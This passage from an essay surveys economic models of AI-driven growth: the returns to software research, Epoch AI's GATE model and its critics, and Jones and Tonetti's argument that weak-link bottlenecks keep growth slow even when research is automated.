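| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |

Four of the five central values are above one, but only one range lies entirely above it. All five central values exceed 0.68, so all would produce acceleration in the simplified version of the six-year simulation. Only the four above one would also let software accelerate with no extra chips and no automation elsewhere.

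Small differences in r have a large effect on timing. Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's results for three areas of AI, which gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, or an r of about 1.39. They assume the first doubling of software quality takes 4.5 months. Each later doubling takes 76% as long as the one before, so progress is ten times as fast after about a year and a half. If nothing intervened, software quality would become infinite about two months later.

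A λ of 1.40 is hard to believe, because it means doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress. With λ at 1 and the same r, the tenfold speed-up would take almost two years. With Tadepalli's r of 1.07, it would take more than seven and a half years, and software would have to become about 10^15 times better in that time. Davidson and Houlden assume that software can improve by a total factor of between 10^6 and 10^16. So if r is only just above one, software could reach that limit before progress sped up much.

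The data have several weaknesses. Most estimates measure how efficiently developers train AI models, but the number of AI researchers that a set of chips can run depends on how efficiently the trained models run. Computing power also grew very quickly during the period the data cover, and some of the apparent progress in software may have been possible only because of that growth, in which case the estimates of r are too high. But most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after the main training, which would make the estimates of r too low. Research input is also hard to measure. Ho and Whitfill counted people who published papers in each field, so they missed people in neighbouring fields whose work also helped.

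Tadepalli's main measure uses the cost of running AI models, but covers a small set of openly available models over about a year and a half. By itself, this measure would give an r of about 1.36, but Tadepalli combined it with three estimates of training efficiency, which lowered the result. Published estimates of efficiency growth differ by a factor of ten, and the figures for staff and efficiency cover different years.

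A high r may not be enough either. Many copies of a weak AI system may be unable to do some research tasks at all, just as ten thousand first-year students might never match one outstanding researcher. Tadepalli therefore adds a second condition, that AI must become cheaper to run and also take over the remaining human tasks quickly enough.

Tadepalli estimated the second rate using data from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, on the length of tasks AI can complete. This length, measured by the time a skilled person needs, has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Each doubling would let AI take over roughly 60% of the research work left to people. The central estimate is more than three times what acceleration requires, so efficiency is the more likely obstacle.

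Tadepalli then drew 200,000 combinations of input values from their plausible ranges, and progress accelerated in 49% of them. Tadepalli does not treat this figure as a probability, because it depends on the ranges chosen. Learning the true rate of efficiency growth would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether progress accelerates, more than learning all the other inputs together. Progress never accelerated in the fifth of cases with the slowest efficiency growth, but it accelerated in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

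Davidson and Houlden ran a similar exercise and put the chance of acceleration at about 60%. They also estimated about a 60% chance of at least three years of AI progress in a single year, and about a 20% chance of at least ten. The economy could change much more slowly than AI.

All of these calculations assume that research can absorb any number of AI researchers. Trammell doubts this in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). Researchers have to finish some experiments before they can design others, and large teams duplicate work, so today's tools limit how many researchers can be useful at once. That limit may rarely have mattered in the past, because researchers were scarce. If they became vastly more numerous, progress would also depend on how fast the tools for coordinating them improved. Trammell still thinks that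 automating research would probably produce a technological explosion, but he thinks past growth rates are not enough evidence to predict one, and especially not to predict when it would happen. He suggests giving the same problem to larger and larger groups of AI agents to see when extra agents stop helping.

Software research also needs computing power for experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) examines this need as a possible limit, but Tadepalli's model leaves it out. An r close to one is therefore weak evidence that software progress could accelerate by itself, though it is enough to justify a scenario in which it does.

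### Whether software is too small to matter

Even very fast progress in AI software might have little effect on the economy. The leading AI companies employ only thousands of researchers, and a forecaster using Hulten's theorem would weight their work by its tiny share of GDP. Aghion and his co-authors note that computers became about 10^11 times faster after the Second World War, yet economic growth did not speed up.

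They also consider a case in which AI improves itself until it far exceeds human intelligence. If production still needs physical work, the direct effect on output could be modest, because AI would make only the cognitive tasks cheap. The larger effect would come through research. If the AI could work out how to make physical tasks more productive, with better machines, materials or energy sources, faster progress would spread to the rest of the economy. But they warn that the laws of nature may limit these improvements. For instance, power stations are much closer to their physical limits than early computers were.

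The size of the software industry is a poor guide to its importance for growth, because the condition for acceleration does not include software's share of GDP. A sector matters through its effect on other sectors, and better software increases the supply of AI labour wherever AI can do the work.

But much depends on how much of the other work AI can do. If it does only 5% of production tasks, a million-fold rise in AI labour would directly raise output only about twofold, even after investment had caught up. If it does 5% of research tasks outside software and chips, effective research there would also only double. In the worked example, doubling research raised TFP by 8% over ten years. In the six-year simulation, software could therefore advance extremely fast for several years before there was anything unusual in GDP.

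The economic effect would be much larger if AI could do most research in other fields. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers the decade after AI matches human researchers. In a scenario it treats as conservative, total global research effort grows about fivefold every year, or by a factor of ten million over the decade. After allowing for duplicated effort and for research getting harder, the paper suggests that a large enough increase in research might produce a century's worth of technological progress in ten years.

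The formula from the worked example shows roughly how much research input that would take. A century of TFP growth at 1% a year would multiply TFP by 2.7. Fitting that growth into a decade would require research input of about 55 times its usual level throughout, if λ is 1, β is 3 and discoveries reach the economy without delay. If λ is 0.5 and β is 1.5, the multiple rises to about 460. Both multiples are far below ten million, so research could be much harder to speed up than the scenario assumes and still greatly change a ten-year forecast.

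That calculation assumes that AI labour can replace every part of research, including experiments and clinical trials, and that firms can use the results immediately. In a 2025 revision of their survey, Trammell and Korinek conclude that automating research may not be enough by itself to transform growth, but that fully automating production would be.

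## The case that automating production matters more than automating research

Suppose machines could do every job except research, which people continued at today's pace. Trammell and Korinek expect growth to rise dramatically even then, because machines that can do workers' jobs can also build more machines.

Institutional forecasts include only a small part of this reinvestment loop. In their models, Acemoglu and the IMF economists let firms invest more when productivity rises, but people still do most of the work, so there are soon too few workers to use the extra machines.

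### Growth from investment alone

Economists often describe production with this equation:

Y = A · K^α · L^(1−α)

Y is output, A is technology (TFP), K is capital and L is labour. The exponent α is capital's share of income, about a third today. Suppose that technology and the workforce never change, that the economy invests a share s of its output, and that a fraction δ of its capital wears out each year. Capital then grows at this rate:

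growth rate of K = s · (Y/K) − δ

When α is a third, doubling the capital stock reduces Y/K, output per unit of capital, by 37%. Growth stops once investment is only enough to replace the machines that wear out.

If machines take over workers' jobs, α rises. At 0.95, doubling the capital stock reduces output per unit of capital by only about 3%, and even a thousandfold increase reduces it by less than a third. When α reaches 1, labour drops out of the equation and leaves Y = A · K. Output per unit of capital then stays the same however much capital there is, and the economy grows at a constant rate:

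growth rate of Y = s · A − δ

Trammell and Korinek interpret A in this case as the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. Suppose that each year, each machine can build one copy of itself, the economy invests 30% of its output, and 5% of machines wear out. Output then grows by 25% a year with no inventions and no population growth. If each machine produces only a quarter of its own value in a year, growth is 2.5%. Growth is fast only if the machines that replace workers are also cheap compared with what they produce.

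Ordinary research would speed this economy up further. If A rises by 1% a year, growth of 25% becomes about 28% after ten years.

Land and other natural resources set a limit, because investment cannot produce more of them. They earn less than 5% of income today, according to Trammell and Korinek. If their share stays at 5%, α can rise no higher than 0.95, and long-run growth with a fixed workforce becomes:

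growth rate of Y = growth rate of A ÷ (1 − α)

When TFP grows by 1% a year, output grows by 1.5% a year if α is a third and by 20% if α is 0.95. If TFP stops growing, output eventually stops growing too. Growth can therefore continue without new ideas only for a time, though possibly a long one, since capital can multiply a thousandfold before land limits growth much.

Growth could also speed up before machines can do every job. If machines could make other machines but people still had to help produce consumer goods, capital might grow by 25% a year and consumption by about 8%. The consumption figure assumes that capital's share of income in the consumer goods sector (α) is a third and that the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour (σ) is exactly one. With a lower elasticity, the need for labour would slow consumption growth further.

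Even if robots never get cheaper, one that costs more than a worker today becomes worth building once wages have risen far enough. Trammell and Korinek therefore expect nearly full automation eventually, provided that machines able to do all work can be built at some price, however high. This argument doesn't establish when that would happen.

### The cost of a machine worker

Erdil and Besiroglu estimated whether machine workers would be cheap enough. In their model, technology is fixed and the economy can invest either in ordinary capital or in AI systems that do people's jobs. Growth exceeds 30% a year if:

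c < $150,000 · s^(10/7)

Here c is the cost of an AI system that does the work of one person. To estimate it, they assumed that the human brain performs the equivalent of about 10^15 calculations a second. Enough computing power to match the brain cost about $15,000 at 2023 prices. At that cost, the economy would have to invest about 20% of its output, a normal rate for a Western country.

The result is very sensitive to c. If the brain performs 10^16 calculations a second, which is also plausible, c rises to $150,000 and the economy would have to invest everything it produces. Cheaper chips could bring c back down. The price of a given amount of computing falls by 90% in about eight years at the rate Erdil and Besiroglu cite.

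The calculation leaves out the cost of robots, however, and an industrial welding robot costs around $100,000. If every machine worker needed one, growth with 20% investment would be about 7% instead of 30%, before subtracting the machines that wear out. Office work needs no robots, but an economy that automated only office work would still depend on people for all other work. The calculation also leaves out the rise in chip prices that a rush to build machine workers would cause.

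Another objection is that adding workers does not necessarily make anyone richer. If the human population doubled and technology stayed the same, output might double while income per person did not change. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that most people consume far less than the richest residents of their own country, so output could rise enormously without new products. But they accept part of the objection and expect explosive growth to be significantly harder to reach if AI cannot speed up research.

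### How automated production strengthens research

Erdil and Besiroglu also combine the reinvestment loop with the idea loop. Once output can buy machine workers, the economy can increase every important input by investing, and the two loops together bring increasing returns. In the notation used here, growth accelerates if:

α + λ/β > 1

This is equivalent to the previous section's condition for an economy with automated research, λ/(1 − α) > β. With λ/β at 0.32, the condition requires α to exceed 0.68, about twice its present value. Full automation of production would raise α to nearly 1, and growth would then accelerate even if research got harder much faster than it has so far.

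The two camps therefore agree on much of the mathematics but disagree about which number AI will change. Davidson and colleagues emphasise chips and software, where λ/β is high. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that λ/β is low across the whole economy and expect AI to raise α.

Even a one-time rise in the level of output could produce explosive growth for a while. If AI made 90% of tasks almost free and the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) were 0.5, output would rise about 100-fold, which is enough to sustain growth of 30% a year for more than 17 years. Erdil and Besiroglu consider this their weakest argument, because the world may lack the chips for so many AI workers, and the rise in output could take much longer.

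Erdil and Besiroglu also think AI that can do most jobs would remove a limit on growth that electricity and computers left in place. With those technologies, people still had to do most of the work, and investment could not produce more people. This is their response to a comparison Aghion and Bunel used for one of their estimates, which suggests that AI might not raise growth much above its usual rate because electricity and computers did not. If AI that can do most jobs arrives this century, Erdil and Besiroglu consider explosive growth about as likely as not, and they think a probability below 20% is unreasonably low.

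### How much of AI's value lies outside research

Measured by wages, almost all the work AI could take over lies outside research. There are about 10 million researchers, by the figures Trammell and Korinek use, in a world workforce of about 3.6 billion. In *AI and explosive growth redux* (2025), Potlogea and Ho, two members of the Epoch AI team behind GATE, put the world's total pay at about $50 trillion a year and expect AI to capture much of it under full automation. If researchers earn five times the average, their pay comes to roughly $0.7 trillion of that total.

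But wages are a poor guide to what research is worth. In a world economy of $110 trillion, the worked example's 8% gain from doubling research input, with no lag, would be worth almost $9 trillion a year, more than ten times the pay of all researchers. The 49% gain from a tenfold increase would be worth about $54 trillion a year, similar to the world's entire wage bill. With an eight-year lag, it would be worth about $16 trillion a year. These comparisons are rough, but they show that wages alone are not enough to tell whether automating production or research is worth more. That depends on how far AI multiplies research and how soon the results reach the economy.

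A better reason to focus on production is that research may depend on it. Companies learn by making and selling things, and laboratories may need that knowledge. If so, a huge number of automated researchers would eventually run short of new information unless the rest of the economy grew too. Trammell and Korinek suggest that AI development may face this limit, because developers have already used much of the internet as training data and may next need records of what people learn at work.

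However, AI might automate research first. Trammell and Korinek cite a study by Eloundou and colleagues in which scientists and researchers were the most exposed to AI of 11 occupational groups. They also calculate that if AI software were as efficient as the brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, which would match the number of human researchers in the world. This computing capacity has been doubling about every ten months. Even if automated research sped up growth only temporarily, the machines that automate everything else could arrive sooner. Forecasters who expect most of the gain to come from automating production may therefore still need to model research to predict when that gain will arrive.

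### How GATE works

In March 2025 Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, released GATE (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous), a model that simulates the reinvestment loop (Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues, 2025). Erdil and Besiroglu both helped create it. Its three modules cover computing, automation and production.

**Computing.** The economy can spend money on chips, on research into better hardware and on research into better software. Hardware efficiency, H, is the amount of computing that a dollar buys, and it improves according to an idea production function with money as the input:

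growth rate of H = θ · (spending on hardware research)^λ · H^(−β)

Software efficiency, S, follows an equation of the same form. Both slow down further as they approach an assumed maximum.

Effective compute, C, is the stock of computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software. It changes each year as follows:

change in C = C · (growth rate of S − δ) + (spending on new chips) · H · S

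Better software improves every chip already in use, while better hardware improves only new ones. About 30% of chips wear out each year. Spending on chips also buys less when the economy expands quickly, because a new chip factory takes around two years to start production. This partly answers the objection that Erdil and Besiroglu's earlier calculation ignored rising chip prices.

**Automation.** Some of the effective compute goes into training AI systems and the rest into running them. Training determines which tasks AI can do:

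share automated = f₀ + (1 − f₀) · (log C_T − log C_start) ÷ (log C_full − log C_start)

C_T is the computing used to train the most capable system, adjusted for letting that system compute for longer on hard tasks. The automated share of tasks starts at f₀ (10% by default), begins to rise when C_T passes C_start, and reaches 100% at C_full. C_full defaults to 10^36.5 calculations, a figure based on comparisons with the human brain and evolution. Between the two thresholds, each tenfold increase in C_T automates roughly another 15% of tasks.

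The computing left for running AI determines how many "digital workers" there are. On each automated task:

digital workers = computing used on the task ÷ computing needed to match one person

**Production.** People and digital workers together perform the economy's tasks, and the combined total is T. The default σ between tasks is about 0.6, so tasks that only people can do are weak links. Output is then:

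Y = A · T^(1−α) · K^α

K is all capital other than computing, and α is 0.35 by default. Users can also add a fixed input such as land.

In GATE, an imaginary planner divides output among consumption, chips, the two kinds of research and other capital to give people the most valuable consumption over time. More spending on AI automates more tasks, which raises output and allows more spending on AI. Once AI can do every task, the economy can increase T by buying chips and K by buying other machines. Doubling both doubles output, so GATE then behaves like Y = A · K.

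### The research that GATE leaves out

GATE is more detailed than any of the institutional models, but total factor productivity (TFP), the A in its production function, never changes. AI can improve chips and software, but no other research affects output. A new drug or a better battery adds nothing, whether a person or a machine discovers it. Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues state that this version does not allow AI to automate research, or anything else that affects output mainly through TFP. GATE treats a chemist like any other worker whose tasks can be automated, much as the Goldman Sachs and OECD estimates do.

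In the model, digital workers do no research, even in computing. The input to research is money, so AI speeds up progress only by making the economy richer. Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues therefore took a λ of 0.4 for human researchers and multiplied it by 0.35, because extra money buys a smaller proportional increase in research labour. This lowers λ/β from 5.2 to about 1.8 for hardware and from 1.25 to about 0.44 for software.

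The discount makes sense if skilled researchers are scarce. If AI could do their work, money could buy far more research and much of the reason for the discount would disappear. Potlogea and Ho explain that, in GATE, software can improve thousands of times over in one year only if the whole economy grows by more than 1,000%. GATE therefore cannot produce the scenario that Davidson and Houlden study, in which AI software improves rapidly while the rest of the economy barely changes.

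The main reason for leaving out general research is mathematical. Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues write that if TFP could respond to research, growth would accelerate towards infinity "under many parameter values". The planner has to compare plans by the consumption they provide, which is hard if consumption has no limit. The model would also need limits on energy, heat and raw materials.

This problem is hard to avoid because full automation takes α close to 1, and α + λ/β > 1 then holds for almost any β. Acemoglu left research out because he expected it to add little within ten years, whereas GATE leaves it out largely because it would add more than the model could handle. GATE acknowledges that its estimates may be too low as a result. It lists research outside computing among the most wanted additions, partly to test whether growth really levels off after full automation, as it does in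 models where growth comes only from investment.

### What GATE predicts

Potlogea and Ho reported the main results in June 2025. They also tested three brakes outside the default model. One makes the planner underestimate the benefits of research, to reflect the fact that private investors collect only part of them. Another makes it uncertain how many tasks AI will ever be able to do. The third stops workers from moving to new tasks when AI takes over their old ones.

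| Share of tasks automated | Default model | With all three brakes |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | World growth can exceed 20% a year | – |
| 40% | – | 12% a year |
| 50% to 70% | Growth passes 30% a year | – |
| About 100% | – | Growth passes 30% a year |

The 12% figure is similar to the fastest growth East Asian economies achieved in the twentieth century. The results surprised Potlogea and Ho, who had expected the remaining human tasks to hold growth back more.

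Much of the growth at 30% automation is a one-time rise in the level of output that arrives very quickly. With the default values, raising the automated share from 10% to 30% can increase output by about 50% if other capital stays the same, or by about 90% once that capital has caught up. If this takes three years, growth averages between 15% and 24% a year. Spread over 30 years, the same increase would add only about 1.4 to 2.1 percentage points a year. The result therefore depends heavily on how fast AI takes over tasks. The planner adopts AI as soon as it is worthwhile, while institutions assume years of slow adoption.

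The amount of investment is even harder to believe. In the default simulation, the optimal AI investment for 2025 is $25 trillion, about 50 times the cost of OpenAI's $500 billion Stargate project. Epoch AI's announcement of the model, also titled *GATE* (2025), had put the figure at nearly $20 trillion. The limit on research benefits barely changes the total. Adding uncertainty about automation reduces AI investment from 24% of world output to about 15%, still far above what investors have actually spent.

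Potlogea and Ho take this as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, since automating $50 trillion worth of work sooner would justify a very large upfront cost. They also accept that GATE may be wrong in ways investors can see. The second explanation seems at least as likely, since the announcement calls the investment figure unrealistic and links it to the assumption that AI can do physical work without robots or other extra equipment.

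With GATE's default settings, the world economy grows by 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely. Epoch AI warns in its guide to the model that the outputs are not Epoch's own forecasts, and that the numbers are much less reliable than the general patterns.

### Reviews and replies

In *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* (2025), the economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin put the chance of 23% growth in 2027 at about one in a thousand. Benzell pointed out that output would have to rise by that much on average across the whole world economy, including cleaning in India and mining by hand in Africa.

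They also changed the settings. Fradkin reduced the range of computing over which automation happens, which moved the boom from 2027 to 2028. He found this worrying because nobody knows the right value. Benzell raised the computing needed for full automation to the maximum the website allowed and still got 10% world growth in 2030. He thought a useful planning tool should at least allow for a future in which growth does not take off.

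They also criticize GATE's production function. It uses one elasticity of substitution, σ, for every pair of tasks, so trimming a hedge and driving a bus are as hard to substitute for each other as any two steps in a single job. Automating a task may also be worth very little. Benzell and Fradkin used AI to transcribe their podcast, for example, but Fradkin said they probably would have gone without a transcript otherwise.

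Ben Golub, an economist who reviewed the model for Epoch AI, was more positive. He praised its treatment of hardware and software and recommended publishing the paper. His main concern was that σ never changes, whereas AI might at first do routine work that makes experienced employees more valuable, then later supervise or replace them. He also wanted more discussion of new tasks that could appear as AI takes over old ones, such as taking part in trials of drugs that AI has developed.

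Golub disagreed that GATE accumulates labour. A digital worker is a program that someone can switch on or off, so he thought it more accurate to say that the economy accumulates algorithms, software and specialised equipment. Algorithms are ideas, so GATE is not really an example of growth without new ideas. Its digital workers multiply partly because research keeps improving chips and software.

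Potlogea and Ho reply that GATE has critics on both sides. Sceptics say it ignores robotics, slow adoption and market power, while some AI researchers say it is too cautious because it leaves out self-improving software and TFP growth. They conclude that people should be less confident both in predicting explosive growth and in ruling it out. That conclusion seems reasonable, but criticism from both sides does not show that GATE's numbers are roughly right, because there is no reason to expect the errors to cancel out.

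### Where GATE and the institutions differ

The gap between GATE and the institutional forecasts comes mainly from how much work AI takes over and what happens to the extra output.

| | Task-based estimates | GATE |
|---|---|---|
| Work that AI takes over or speeds up | 4.6% of tasks (Acemoglu) to 30% (Aghion and Bunel) | Eventually all tasks |
| Gain on each task | A fixed saving | Grows with the number of digital workers |
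| Use of the extra output | Little or no extra investment | Repeated investment in AI and other capital |
| Research on chips and software | Left out | Included, with money as the input |
| All other research | Left out | Left out |

Both differences are necessary for lasting fast growth. If automation stopped for good at 30% of tasks, output in GATE would settle at no more than about 1.9 times its original path, and growth would fall back to the rate of population growth. If AI could do every task but nobody reinvested the extra output, there would be no money for more digital workers.

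Research on chips and software also helps explain the gap, because it lets each round of investment buy more digital workers. But GATE and Acemoglu's 0.66% estimate both leave out AI's effect on science in general, so the difference between them doesn't measure what forecasters miss by omitting it. A bank that adopted GATE would get a much higher growth forecast that still excluded the effects of discoveries in medicine or energy.

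## The case that bottlenecks keep growth slow even with automated research

In GATE, tasks that only people can do limit output, but the planner automates them so quickly that growth accelerates sharply anyway. Charles Jones, the growth economist who put the economy-wide β at about 3, expects this automation to take decades. Unlike the institutions, he models AI's effect on research as well as production. In his main simulation, growth still rises by only half a percentage point over the next 50 years.

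### Unlimited software and a 2% gain

Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that weak links will delay most of AI's benefits. The space shuttle Challenger exploded after launch in 1986 because cold weather had made a rubber seal called an O-ring brittle, and better engines or computers would not have saved it. Similarly, computers can calculate very fast, but people still have to decide which hypothesis to test.

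Software accounts for about 2% of US GDP. If AI made it free and unlimited, the economy would be only 2% richer, according to Jones (2026) in the talk *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. People would still need food, housing and medical care, and providing them would take as much non-software work as before.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, derive the formula behind this example. If AI makes a group of tasks unlimited, and those tasks account for a share s of GDP, then:

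new output ÷ old output = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

If s is 2% and the elasticity of substitution (σ) is 0.5, unlimited software raises output by 2%. The gain is 6% if σ is 0.75, and less than 1% if σ is 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer. If σ were one or higher, unlimited software would make output infinite. That is hard to believe, which is one reason they think σ must be below one.

They also consider unlimited AI for all cognitive work, which they take to be a third of GDP. With σ at 0.3, output rises by a little under 20%. In the published essay, Jones makes a similar calculation for AI that replaces half of all economic inputs and gets 19%. This calculation is described in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a blog post by the managing editor of the journal that published the essay. The formula gives 19% when σ is 0.2.

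These figures are low partly because they leave out any work the displaced workers would do afterwards. If programmers and the other resources behind software moved to other industries, the gain would rise from 2% to about 4%. If all cognitive workers moved into the remaining jobs and did them equally well, the gain would rise from almost 20% to nearly 50%, even without extra capital. Retraining on that scale would take many years, so the lower figures may be closer to the truth at first.

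Computers provide some historical evidence for a low σ. A chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of US business income that goes to computers fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% recently. When an input becomes abundant and its share of income falls, other inputs are probably holding output back. Jones and Tonetti also cite studies of how easily capital can replace labour, most of which put the elasticity of substitution between 0.3 and 0.7. They treat these estimates as upper limits for σ, because the studies include the effect of firms automating more tasks.

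Jones's historical argument applies to research too. Electricity, semiconductors and the internet all automated some of the work of finding new ideas, but US income per person has still grown by about 2% a year for 150 years. In the talk, he raises the possibility that such inventions kept growth from slowing, and that AI is the next one.

### Why the last research tasks matter most

The same reasoning applies within a laboratory. Suppose a research project consists of ten equal steps, each with its own team. When σ is 0.5, the project takes as long as all the steps added together. Suppose AI learns to do two steps perfectly and instantly, and the people who did them are spread evenly across the other eight teams. Each team is now 25% larger and finishes its step in 20% less time. Eight steps at 80% of their old length take 64% as long as the original ten, so research goes about 1.6 times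 as fast.

If AI perfectly automates a share s of the tasks, it multiplies research input by 1/(1 − s)². Automating half the tasks gives a factor of 4, and automating 90% gives a factor of 100. The last tasks matter far more than the early ones because each time AI removes a bottleneck, more researchers can work on those that remain. If discoveries reached the economy without delay, TFP in the ten-year worked example would rise by about 5% at 20% automation and 21% at 50%, and it would triple at 90%.

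AI that works perfectly and costs nothing is an extreme case. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, allows for AI that is only somewhat better than people. (He and Charles Jones are the two Joneses who wrote with Aghion about machines in research.) In his model, a laboratory with a fixed budget divides its money between people and machines. The result depends on the share of tasks machines can do, how good they are at those tasks, and how strongly the other tasks limit progress. With σ at 0.5, his model gives:

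speed-up = 1 ÷ (s/√C + 1 − s)²

C is how much work a dollar buys from AI, compared with what it buys from a person. The table compares each case with a laboratory in which people do everything.

| Share of tasks AI does | AI 4 times as cost-effective | AI 100 times as cost-effective | Perfect, free AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 3.3 | 4 |
| 90% | 3.3 | 28 | 100 |
| 99% | 3.9 | 84 | 10,000 |

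Very fast research requires AI that is both much better than people and able to do nearly all the tasks. If AI can do only half of them, improving it soon stops helping. Even a superintelligent AI could not raise the research speed-up from 3.3 times to more than 4. And if AI is only four times as cost-effective as people, taking over the last few tasks adds little.

Benjamin Jones uses this model to answer a question from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, about the "marginal returns to intelligence". The return equals the share of the research budget spent on machines. Suppose AI does half the tasks. If it is as cost-effective as people, making it 1% better speeds up research by 0.5%. If it is 100 times as cost-effective, the same improvement speeds up research by 0.09%, because the laboratory spends about 91% of its budget on people to do the other half.

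How much of the work AI can do also depends on how broadly one defines the goal. AI may do almost all the work of predicting a protein's structure, but to turn that structure into a cancer drug, researchers still have to find a compound that disrupts the disease without serious side effects, then test it in cells, animals and people. A forecaster who judged AI by its success with protein structures would greatly overestimate how much it speeds up the development of cancer treatments. Benjamin Jones also warns of "double bottlenecks", because weak links elsewhere in the economy would limit the value of faster research.

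More research may also lead to less ambitious discoveries. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) models companies that invent by combining existing ideas. AI makes it easier to combine ideas from distant fields, which is risky but can lead to radical inventions. It also helps rivals, so each new product stays ahead for less time and risky projects earn less. Past a certain level of automation, companies in the model may switch to safer, smaller improvements. Total knowledge can still grow faster because inventions come more often, but in some cases its growth slows.

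### Automation and US growth since 1950

Jones and Tonetti use historical data to estimate how quickly the economy removes its weak links. In their model, producing anything requires a fixed set of tasks, and either people or machines can do each one. A firm automates a task once a machine becomes cheaper than a worker.

On the day of the switch, the machine and the worker cost the same, so the firm gains nothing. The gain comes later, because the machine keeps improving much faster than the worker would have. Jones and Tonetti express this as:

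TFP growth = improvement in people and everything else + capital's share of income × (improvement in machines − improvement in people)

TFP in the US private business sector grew by 1.2% a year between 1950 and 2023. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improved at theirs. Capital's share of income averaged 35%, so machines' faster improvement accounts for essentially all of the growth. All other causes together, including people's own improvement, added nothing or slightly reduced it.

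They also estimate that at least 87% of TFP growth since 1950 would have disappeared if firms had stopped automating new tasks that year, even with machines still improving at the old ones. The tasks still done by people would have held output back, however good machines became at the rest. In this account, better technology raises growth mainly when firms can use it for more tasks.

To make these estimates, Jones and Tonetti needed to know how many tasks firms had automated in each decade, which no official statistics record. They considered hiring research assistants to search the literature, but used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool instead. The tool listed at least 100 essential tasks for each industry, all of which people could do in principle, and then estimated how far firms had automated each task at ten-year intervals.

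By this measure, machines did about 33% of private-sector tasks in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Each year, firms automated about 1.7% of the tasks that people still did. In 2023 people did only 19% of the tasks but received 58% of the income, as one would expect if their tasks were the weak links.

The least convincing part of the method is its use of ChatGPT to estimate the rate of automation. If the true rate were half of that estimate, the estimated minimum advantage of machines over people would fall from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1, and causes other than automation could explain almost all of past growth. In the January 2026 version of *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti called this measurement the key "weak link" in their results and warned that the numbers would probably change, which they have. In that version, the minimum advantage was at least 5 points, and freezing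 automation in 1950 eliminated essentially all growth.

Jones and Tonetti also assume that firms tend to automate the tasks with the highest labour costs first. They think this is reasonable because machines are often good at tasks that people find hard, such as complex mathematics, but bad at walking and handling objects, which people find easy. They acknowledge that nobody has yet tested this assumption with data.

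### A slow acceleration

Jones and Tonetti add an idea production function to simulate the future. New ideas improve machines, and better machines take over more tasks in both production and research. This raises output, part of which pays for more research. The model therefore includes both the idea loop and the reinvestment loop. They set λ at 1 and use a value equivalent to a β of 3, as in the worked example.

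They run the model with two sets of assumptions. The main case continues the pattern of the whole private sector since 1950. In the other, machines everywhere improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry. The table's results come from the March 2026 version.

| | Past patterns continue | Whole economy behaves like the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| How much faster machines improve than people | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
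| Human tasks automated each year at the start | 1.7% | About 4% |
| Growth in income per person at the start | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% by 2075 | Over 6% by 2030, almost 10% by 2040 |
| Income per person in the long term | 13% above its old trend in 2060 | Infinite around 2060 |

In Jones and Tonetti's main case, AI adds an average of about 0.3 percentage points a year to growth over the next four decades, and less at first. A bank or budget office that used their model would include automated research and still publish an unremarkable ten-year forecast. This is a stronger defence of the institutions than Acemoglu's, because they calculate the effect of research instead of setting it aside.

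Jones and Tonetti also vary whether some tasks will always require people. If 3% of tasks do, growth eventually falls to about 0.5% a year, the rate at which they assume people improve. If machines can eventually do every task, the growth rate rises without limit. In the main case, these two paths look the same for the next 75 years. In the computer-industry case, the difference matters much sooner, because income becomes infinite around 2060 only if no essential task needs a person forever.

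The main case is less stable than its slow start suggests. Jones and Tonetti combine all the feedback in the model into one number, Φ (phi). When Φ is below one:

long-run growth = Φ × population growth ÷ (1 − Φ)

Jones and Tonetti calculate a Φ of 0.95, so with population growth of 1% a year, income per person would eventually grow by 19% a year. The economy approaches that rate very slowly. At a Φ of 1 or more, growth has no upper limit. Their rough formula for Φ is very sensitive to the initial rate of automation. If firms automated 2% of the remaining human tasks each year instead of 1.7%, Φ would rise to about 1.1. If the true figure were half of 1.7%, Φ would be about 0.6 and long-run growth only about 1.3%. An error of the size they tested for in ChatGPT's estimates could therefore change the long-run outcome completely, though it would matter much less over ten years.

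Jones and Tonetti's simulation also assumes that laboratories use the same mix of people and machines as the rest of the economy, so AI automates research only as fast as other work. Davidson and colleagues assume the opposite in their six-year simulation. Jones and Tonetti show that including research is not enough to produce fast growth, but they do not model what would happen if AI automated research first.

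The projections are still changing. In January, the main case put income per person in 2060 at 19% above its old trend, but by March that had fallen to 13%. In the computer-industry case, projected growth in 2040 had risen from almost 10% to 13% by the May talk. Jones said in the talk that slow growth at first would not make AI's eventual effects small. He expects AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020.

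### Chips, experiments and equipment

Even if AI could do all the thinking in research, it would still need resources for experiments, which in AI research means computing power. A company could run a million automated researchers and still have too few chips to test their ideas. Careful researchers might get around this by choosing better experiments or running smaller ones. Whether they can depends on σ, here the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power.

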